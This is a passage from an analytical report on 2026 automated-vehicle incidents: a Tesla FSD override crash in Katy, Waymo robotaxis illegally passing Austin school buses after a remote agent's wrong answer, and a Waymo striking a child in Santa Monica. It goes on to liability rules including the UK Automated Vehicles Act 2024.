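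NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as the driver's excessive speed and failure to control the car, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines. His blood alcohol level was 0.151 grams per decilitre, almost twice the Texas limit. The Board also drew systemic lessons, calling for cars that detect drunk drivers, monitor drivers better and help to control speed. These measures would be useful even in cars without any automation.

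### The accelerator in Katy

At about 8:03 p.m. on June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street with a 30 mph limit, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was in the front room. The driver, Michael Butler, 44, was delivering food. According to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), he told police he had been using Full Self-Driving (FSD), which obeys traffic signals and changes lanes. He said he changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out". FSD is a Level 2 system, so he had to supervise it throughout.

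Police reconstructed the minute before the crash from video and the car's data. Butler finished a delivery at about 8:02 p.m. and was walking normally and appeared alert, KPRC (2026) reported. He switched FSD back on, then pressed the accelerator near a stop sign, which took the car through the junction, according to Electrek.

Next, FSD signalled a left turn and began to steer left. Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* reports that the accelerator then went down again, the wheel turned right, and the car continued toward Avila's house. Within six seconds the pedal was at 100 percent. The car reached 73 mph, and nobody had touched the brake in the last minute.

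Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had already given a similar account on X, writing that the driver "manually overrode self-driving" and kept the accelerator pressed even after the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On July 15, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirmed that the driver had engaged FSD and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator fully. The Board has not yet determined a probable cause. NHTSA is conducting a special crash investigation, an in-depth study of a single crash. Neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion by early December 2026.

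The word "overrode" caused confusion. TTNews paraphrased Elluswamy as saying that the system was not engaged at the time of the crash. Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) argues that "overridden" is probably somewhat misleading, because in the Key Largo crash the driver's foot on the accelerator had overridden the speed control but not the steering, though the post's author was not certain how FSD responds. Published accounts of the Katy crash do not establish whether Butler or the software turned the wheel to the right. Data on the turning force applied to the wheel might settle that, if the car saved them.

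### How a car records its driver's foot

An *event data recorder* is usually part of the airbag module. It continually overwrites a few seconds of measurements and saves them when it detects a crash. In the Spring crash, it preserved speed and accelerator use for the last five seconds before impact. A manufacturer's logs can cover a longer period and show whether automation was on. The Katy investigators had the airbag module, camera footage and data on steering, braking, acceleration and speed. Butler had agreed to the download.

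A modern accelerator pedal controls the motor electronically rather than through a cable. Sensors measure how far the pedal has moved, and a computer converts their signals into a percentage of the pedal's full travel. Pedals normally have two sensors so that the computer can detect a fault if they disagree. The recorder therefore stores an electrical signal, and investigators infer from it what the driver's foot was doing.

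Investigators can test that inference against other evidence. A pedal reading of 100 percent should coincide with a rapid rise in speed, and the steering angle should match the direction the car turned. In Spring, the recorded pedal movement was "consistent with driver activity", which counts against a sensor stuck at one value. In Katy, video independently shows the car's speed, and the sheriff's office found no evidence of a mechanical malfunction, according to ABC13 Houston's *No evidence of mechanical malfunction found after Tesla crash that killed grandmother* (2026). But the video cannot show whether the driver pressed the pedal or a fault produced the signal.

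Investigators often need the companies' help to read these data, and the companies may also be defendants. Tesla and the sheriff's office are both parties to the Katy investigation. Electrek (2026) objected that Elluswamy's post was only Tesla's interpretation of its own logs. The objection is reasonable, given the missing data in the Key Largo case. The NTSB's report makes the pedal reading more credible, although it does not identify who decoded the data.

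### Four explanations for a floored pedal

Even a perfect recording of the pedal cannot show why it was down. *Pedal misapplication* means pressing the accelerator by mistake for the brake. A driver who makes this mistake may press harder as the car speeds up, because he thinks he is braking. The public evidence from Katy bears on that and three other explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
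|---|---|---|
| Butler meant to speed up | He had pressed the accelerator several times nearby and had searched online for "Tesla FSD too timid" | Impatience hardly explains 73 mph toward a house, without braking or steering away |
| He mistook the accelerator for the brake | The pedal reached the floor and he never used the brake | He did not report trying to brake |
| He lost consciousness | His own account, and the lack of any attempt to avoid the house | He seemed well a minute earlier, and tests found no seizure, stroke or heart attack |
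| The car accelerated by itself | The family's lawyers allege it | Police found no mechanical fault, and the pedal data point to the driver |

The medical tests do not rule out a simple faint, which may leave no trace, but Butler's memory is poor evidence that he fainted. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports that the last thing he remembered was driving on Highway 6 with FSD on. If that was before his last delivery, he has also forgotten a period when the video shows him awake and working.

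Elluswamy's point that the accelerator stayed down after the crash does not help much either, because a driver who thought he was braking would probably keep pressing, and an unconscious driver's foot might stay where it was. Video of Butler's face could help distinguish the two, but KPRC's summary of the evidence mentions dash-camera and exterior footage and none of the driver.

Electrek favoured pedal misapplication from the start, and evidence from other crashes gives that view some support. In January 2021, NHTSA rejected a petition alleging sudden unintended acceleration in Teslas, after finding pedal misapplication in every cited crash for which it had event data. This makes a driver's mistake more plausible than the car accelerating on its own, but it doesn't show which mistake Butler made, if he made one.

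### The charge and the lawsuit

Harris County prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter. On July 2 a judge set bail at $150,000, ordered him to wear an ankle monitor and barred him from driving. In Texas, manslaughter means recklessly causing a death, so the reason for the floored pedal is central to the criminal case. The charge fits if Butler deliberately sped up, but it is much harder to sustain if he confused the pedals or fainted without warning.

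The police seem to have looked for evidence of impatience. According to TechSpot, they wrote in the affidavit that he had pressed the accelerator several times in the neighbourhood, "overriding the default FSD speed". His searches from May included the phrase "not aggressive enough". The searches suggest that he found the software too slow, which could explain why he pressed the accelerator at the stop sign, but they are weak evidence that he knowingly drove at more than twice the speed limit toward the end of a street.

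Avila's family sued Butler and Tesla in a Texas court on June 23, before the NTSB had published anything. TTNews reports that they accuse both of negligence and Tesla of deceptive marketing, and claim that Tesla's technology failed to detect the end of the road and stop. The data weaken this last claim because FSD was already steering into a side street when the driver pressed the accelerator. Without that input, the car might never have reached the end of the road. A stronger argument would be that the car should have limited its speed or braked after the override. The accounts published so far do not establish whether emergency braking was available or activated.

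The override may not end the case against Tesla, because the Key Largo jury still assigned the company a share of the fault. But the driver there had pressed the accelerator only lightly, while Butler's was pressed to the floor. The criminal law has also treated the two drivers very differently. The Key Largo driver paid a $1,000 fine, according to Marquette University Law School.

### A preliminary report becomes a verdict

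Within a month, news reports on the Katy crash went from blaming the automation to blaming the driver. In June, The Next Web's *A Tesla on Autopilot plowed into a Texas home* presented the driver's unverified claim that Autopilot was on as fact in its headline. After the NTSB's preliminary report, The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* opened with a summary saying that, according to the NTSB, the driver, not FSD, had caused the crash. Notebookcheck wrote that the findings confirmed the driver was "responsible".

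The NTSB had decided neither point. It had reported that the driver floored the accelerator and that all aspects of the crash remained under investigation. When it published its preliminary report on the Spring crash, the agency had warned that "no conclusions about the cause of the crash should be drawn" from the report (NTSB, 2021).

Some journalists were more careful. The Associated Press story *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) fairly described the pedal finding as "suggesting" that the software was not to blame. But Scripps News published the story with a video caption stating that federal investigators said driver error had "caused" the crash. Campbell's headline, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), was accurate because it reported the override without naming a cause.

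News stories can misstate final reports too. The Dallas Express wrote that Tesla had been "cleared of liability" for the Spring crash. The NTSB had found that Autopilot was not in use, which would help Tesla in court, but the agency does not decide liability.

### What may be wrong even if the driver erred

The design of the override has the most evidence behind it. The NTSB has confirmed that the car accepted a fully pressed accelerator and exceeded 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. There is a good reason to let a driver override automation, since he may need to accelerate out of danger or correct a system that is too slow. He does not normally need 73 mph on a residential street. Energy rises with the square of speed, so a car limited to 30 mph would have hit the house with about a sixth of the energy:

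(30/73)² ≈ 0.17

A strict limit would have drawbacks too, for instance if the car's map gave the wrong speed limit or a driver had to avoid a collision. Some cars already reduce power when a driver floors the accelerator with an obstacle just ahead, but mostly at parking speeds. It is unclear whether such a system could have recognised the danger in Katy soon enough.

FSD might also make pedal errors more likely. Electrek reports that many users press the accelerator at stop signs because FSD makes the full stops that NHTSA required. A driver with this habit may keep his foot near the accelerator while the car brakes. Butler's earlier presses fit this habit, but they do not show that he later confused the pedals. To establish a wider problem, NHTSA would need to compare how often pedal errors occur with FSD on and off.

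There is less evidence about what Butler believed the car was doing. NHTSA investigated Autopilot before the 2023 recall and found that the system "invited greater driver confidence" than its weak controls on drivers justified. Butler's searches suggest that he thought FSD was too cautious, which is different from thinking it could handle anything. He may still have seen the accelerator as a way to make the software go faster, without realising that he might then have to brake himself. No published account of the Katy crash mentions whether his car warned him of this, as the Key Largo driver's car had.

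## Austin, 2026: a driverless car, a school bus and a wrong answer from remote staff

The driver in Katy could override the software with his foot, but a robotaxi has no driver, so the person closest to its decisions may be an office worker in another state. On January 12, 2026, one such worker answered a question incorrectly, and a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, then drove past a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. Nobody was hurt.

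### Six vehicles and one "No"

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs the incident from video. At about 7:55 a.m. the bus was stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged signs on the driver's side, were out. The Waymo, a Jaguar with nobody inside, was heading east and was the first vehicle to stop.

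Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles broke the law in all. The Waymo was the only one without a driver, and it had stopped before passing the bus.

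The NTSB published these facts on March 3 and wrote that it had not yet determined the probable cause. Two days later, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), though the article explained further down that the agency still had to determine the cause. The headline made the remote agent, who was more than a thousand miles away, something like a moral crumple zone.

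Shepardson (2026) made a smaller slip in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writing that the passing cars had "prompted" the Waymo to ask its question. The NTSB gave the order of events but did not say that one caused the other. If the software did treat other drivers' illegal passing as evidence about the bus's signals, that would be a serious design fault, and investigators would need the car's logs to show it.

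### The other buses

The agent's wrong answer was the last human act before the car moved, but it cannot explain how Waymo's cars had behaved around Austin's school buses since the start of the school year.

Waymo had already given a different cause for many of those incidents, one that did not involve remote staff. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described a feature meant to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a car was waiting for a stopped school bus, the feature sometimes overrode the rule to stay stopped and moved the car on, because the system had calculated that the car was in the bus's way.

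| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new release widely |
| September 22 | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes its stop arm |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs a fix across the fleet |
| Late November | Austin's school district has counted 19 incidents |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already have the fix |
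| January 12 and 14, 2026 | Waymos pass two more Austin buses, one of them on a special-needs route |
| January 23 | The NTSB opens its investigation, with the district's count at 23 |
| November 6 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

In one of the first 19 cases, according to The Robot Report, a student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo was still in the road. The district said five of the 19 happened after Waymo assured it that new software would solve the problem. Those five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo did not finish installing it until November 17 and some of the cars may have been running the old version. The later cases are better evidence. According to Education Week (2026), the district said its bus cameras kept recording violations after the recall, and Audacy reported more in both December and January.

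The fix programmed the car to stay stopped for a school bus with its signals on. That works only if the software recognises the signals, and the question it sent on January 12 suggests that it could not identify them with confidence. Waymo has since arranged tests with the district's buses to study their lighting patterns, School Bus Fleet reported. Correcting one fault may have exposed another, in which the car waited but relied on a person to identify what it was waiting for. Nobody has published enough about the other winter incidents to say whether remote staff played a part in them.

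### Whether to keep driving

While the fix was in doubt, the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. The head of NHTSA's defects office then emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused, and said when it announced the recall that its recent software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If it had agreed, its car would not have been on East Oltorf Street at 7:55 on a school morning. The refusal is therefore a stronger candidate for a systemic cause than anything about the agent.

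In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who had criticised Cruise, lists other measures that Waymo could have taken, such as putting safety drivers back in the cars or using online school bus trackers to avoid the buses. He also roughly estimates that Waymo's cars pass school buses illegally perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do.

That estimate is hard to check. Human drivers commit thousands of these violations a year in Austin alone, and a fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses that each group encountered. Waymo's safety chief said only that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country, according to Education Week. Koopman also argues that a human who did this dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. But Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, about as much as 15,000 typical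 American drivers, so a few dozen violations by the fleet aren't comparable to a few dozen by one person. His comparison works better as a point about causes. Twenty-three people who pass a bus may do so for 23 different reasons, but Waymo's cars all use the same driving system, so a fault in it will recur until somebody repairs it.

### NHTSA's second look

NHTSA closed its first evaluation in November 2026 and replaced it with a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

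This is hard to reconcile with Austin's figures, in which 19 of the 23 incidents reported by January came before or very soon after the fix was complete. NHTSA must be counting many later incidents that are not on that list, or leaving out many of the early ones. Outsiders cannot tell which. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the agency treated the total as confidential. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation usually requires a camera on the bus, which many districts don't have. Still, if the problem had continued in Austin at its earlier rate, the district's cameras should have recorded it.

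The query can lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. The NTSB was also still investigating at last report. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest.

### What a remote agent sees and is asked

Waymo's software contacts a remote agent when it meets something ambiguous. Agents do not otherwise watch the cars drive. An agent from a common pool answers the request and then returns to the pool. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) says the agent's screen shows live video from the car's outside cameras, a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and a control for rewinding the video. Many requests are simple questions, such as which lane a row of cones is meant to close. In harder cases, the agent can propose a path for the car to follow.

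The exchange usually takes seconds, most of which the remote agent spends looking and deciding. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way signal delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Meanwhile, the software keeps driving or waiting, and often resolves the question before anyone replies.

The January 12 question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?", combines two questions. An agent might answer "No" because the vehicle does not look like a school bus, because its lights seem to be off, or because the picture is unclear and the screen offers no better answer. The NTSB has not said which of these happened, what other answers the screen offered, or how long the agent looked.

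A wrong "No" is also far more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it can send the car past children rather than delay an empty car for a minute. A designer could allow for this by asking about the bus and its lights separately, requiring a second agent to confirm any answer that lets the car move, or keeping the car still until its cameras detected that the arms had folded in. Any of these would have made it less likely that one person's error would send the car past the bus.

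Waymo says its software can reject an agent's advice. In its example, which is convincing, an agent suggests a path, the sensors detect a cyclist about to enter it, and the car waits. The software has good evidence of its own in that case. On January 12 it asked for help because its evidence was doubtful, so it had little basis for overruling the reply. The ability to reject bad advice is therefore decent protection against hitting someone but does little to prevent the car from misreading a signal. This safeguard had failed in a similar way before. According to Hawkins, a reporter at The Verge, Waymo blamed a wrong prompt from a remote worker after one of its cars ran a red light in 2024.

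### What the companies told the Senate

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven companies questions about their remote staff. His office's resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), criticizes all seven for refusing to disclose how often their cars request help.

Waymo disclosed more about its staffing. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half work in the Philippines, where they must hold a Philippine driving licence but don't need an American one. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use staff overseas. Its agents must have had a clean driving record for five years and pass a certification test for each type of request they handle. They retrain every six months, and Waymo randomly tests 45 percent of them for drugs and alcohol every quarter. A separate team, based entirely in the United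 States, deals with collisions and the police.

Markey's report reasonably cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt that cars ignore bad advice. It also raises the possibility that the agent lacked an American licence or received outdated images because of a slow connection. Neither seems likely, because the agent was in Michigan and a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters when both the car and the bus are standing still. Replacing every agent abroad with one in Michigan would therefore not have prevented this error.

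The companies' letters differ on what happens after a remote worker makes a mistake. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, investigates how the error happened and may change its tools or procedures. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote that the company "imposes instant decertification for mistakes" and retrains the agent before they return to live work. Removing an agent who may have misunderstood a rule is sensible, but if the question was badly framed, the next agent will receive the same one. Waymo also judges its agents on both correctness and speed, which could conflict when a picture is unclear. Its letter does not rule out changes to its tools, and it describes an outside audit of its training and practices in 2025.

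Markey had also asked for information on every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo answered on February 17, five weeks after the Austin incident, that this information was confidential. The public learned of the agent's "No" from the NTSB two weeks later. Markey announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and was preparing a bill to regulate it (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

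### The child who ran out in Santa Monica

On January 23, the day the NTSB opened its Austin investigation, another empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. No remote agent had advised the car beforehand. An agent in Novi then called 911 and later guided the car to the side of the road.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency's first account, reported that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video evidence, instead describes five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign by the school. The girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road in front of that vehicle and behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo had just dropped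 off a passenger outside the school and turned the corner. It was traveling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone.

Waymo said the car braked hard as soon as it detected her and had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. According to the company's computer model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so if the model is right, the software's quick reaction probably spared her a worse injury.

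The model compares the software with a person who was also doing 17 mph. It does not address whether a careful person would have been going that fast past a line of parents' cars at drop-off time. A short calculation shows how much a little speed mattered. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever the starting speed. Taking 6 mph as the impact speed, the Waymo's braking removed:

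17² − 6² = 253

A car that began braking at the same point would therefore have stopped before reaching her if it had been traveling at √253, or about 16 mph. For Waymo's hypothetical human driver, who hits her at 14 mph, the same calculation gives √(17² − 14²), or just under 10 mph. A person reacts more slowly than the software, so would have had to drive more slowly to stop in time.

These figures are rough, because the girl was running and a slower car would have reached her at a different moment. They suggest that, with the same software reaction time, the car would have avoided the collision at 15 mph, the limit on the stretch it had just left. But the Waymo was already traveling 8 mph below the limit that applied, slower than many drivers would have gone. NHTSA is investigating whether it showed "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Koopman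 proposed the same test for robotaxis, and comparing the car's speed with the limits isn't enough to decide whether it passed. Neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion by early December 2026.

### Who receives the ticket

Police who stop a driverless car have nobody to ticket, and American states have handled this differently. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic rules. Waymo owns its cars, so Austin's school district could send it $300 tickets based on video from the buses. In California, police long could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation, because the rules assumed a human driver. Since July 2026 they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

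Tickets hold the company responsible without anyone having to decide whether the software or a remote agent erred, but they have little other effect. Waymo, which sells more than 400,000 rides a week, would have owed $5,700 if each of the district's first 19 incidents had led to a ticket. Human drivers can also lose their licences after repeated offences, which is a greater threat than a fine. Koopman proposes a similar system for robotaxis, in which a company that accumulated enough violations would have to stop operating or stay out of certain situations.

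A state that issues permits for driverless cars can already restrict them before anyone is hurt. California's regulator did so when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove into closed construction zones, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The regulator called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety."

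The law could also move in the other direction and place liability on the remote agent. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suggests that a car requesting help might count as a Level 2 vehicle for a few tens of seconds, with the agent as its driver. He makes a reasonable point about companies that want both human help and the label "driverless". But if courts accepted his suggestion, the agent in Novi could face a driver's liability for a one-word answer about a car they could not steer or brake.

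### The British Act

Britain has tried to settle the question before such cars are common. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, to be responsible for each vehicle that the government approves as self-driving. This company will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. It must show that it has the money and competence for the role. When a car travels with nobody in charge of it, a licensed operator has duties too. A person who sits in the driver's seat while the car drives itself cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, but can still be prosecuted over matters such as insurance.

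Under the Act, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix a problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. A company that hides safety information or gives false information commits a crime, with heavier penalties if the concealed danger leads to a death or serious injury. Prosecutors in the Cruise case had to rely on a general American law about false records. To be approved under the Act, self-driving cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A British regulator investigating the Santa Monica collision would therefore have to ask how such a driver would have approached the school.

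The Act separates that work from finding out what happened. Government-appointed inspectors will investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to establish blame or liability. The NTSB has the same purpose, but the inspectors will work within a system that has already named the company responsible. Had the Austin incident happened under these rules, the regulator could have acted against Waymo while the inspectors studied the question on the agent's screen. But naming a company does not guarantee that anyone will discover why its software failed, and the inspectors will depend on company data as much as the NTSB does.

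The government plans to introduce the full scheme in the second half of 2027, after consulting on the safety standard and the detailed rules. It planned to let companies apply from spring 2026 for permits to run small pilots of driverless taxis and buses. In late 2026, the main authorisation system was still in preparation, and no inspector had tested the no-blame approach on a crash involving an authorised vehicle.
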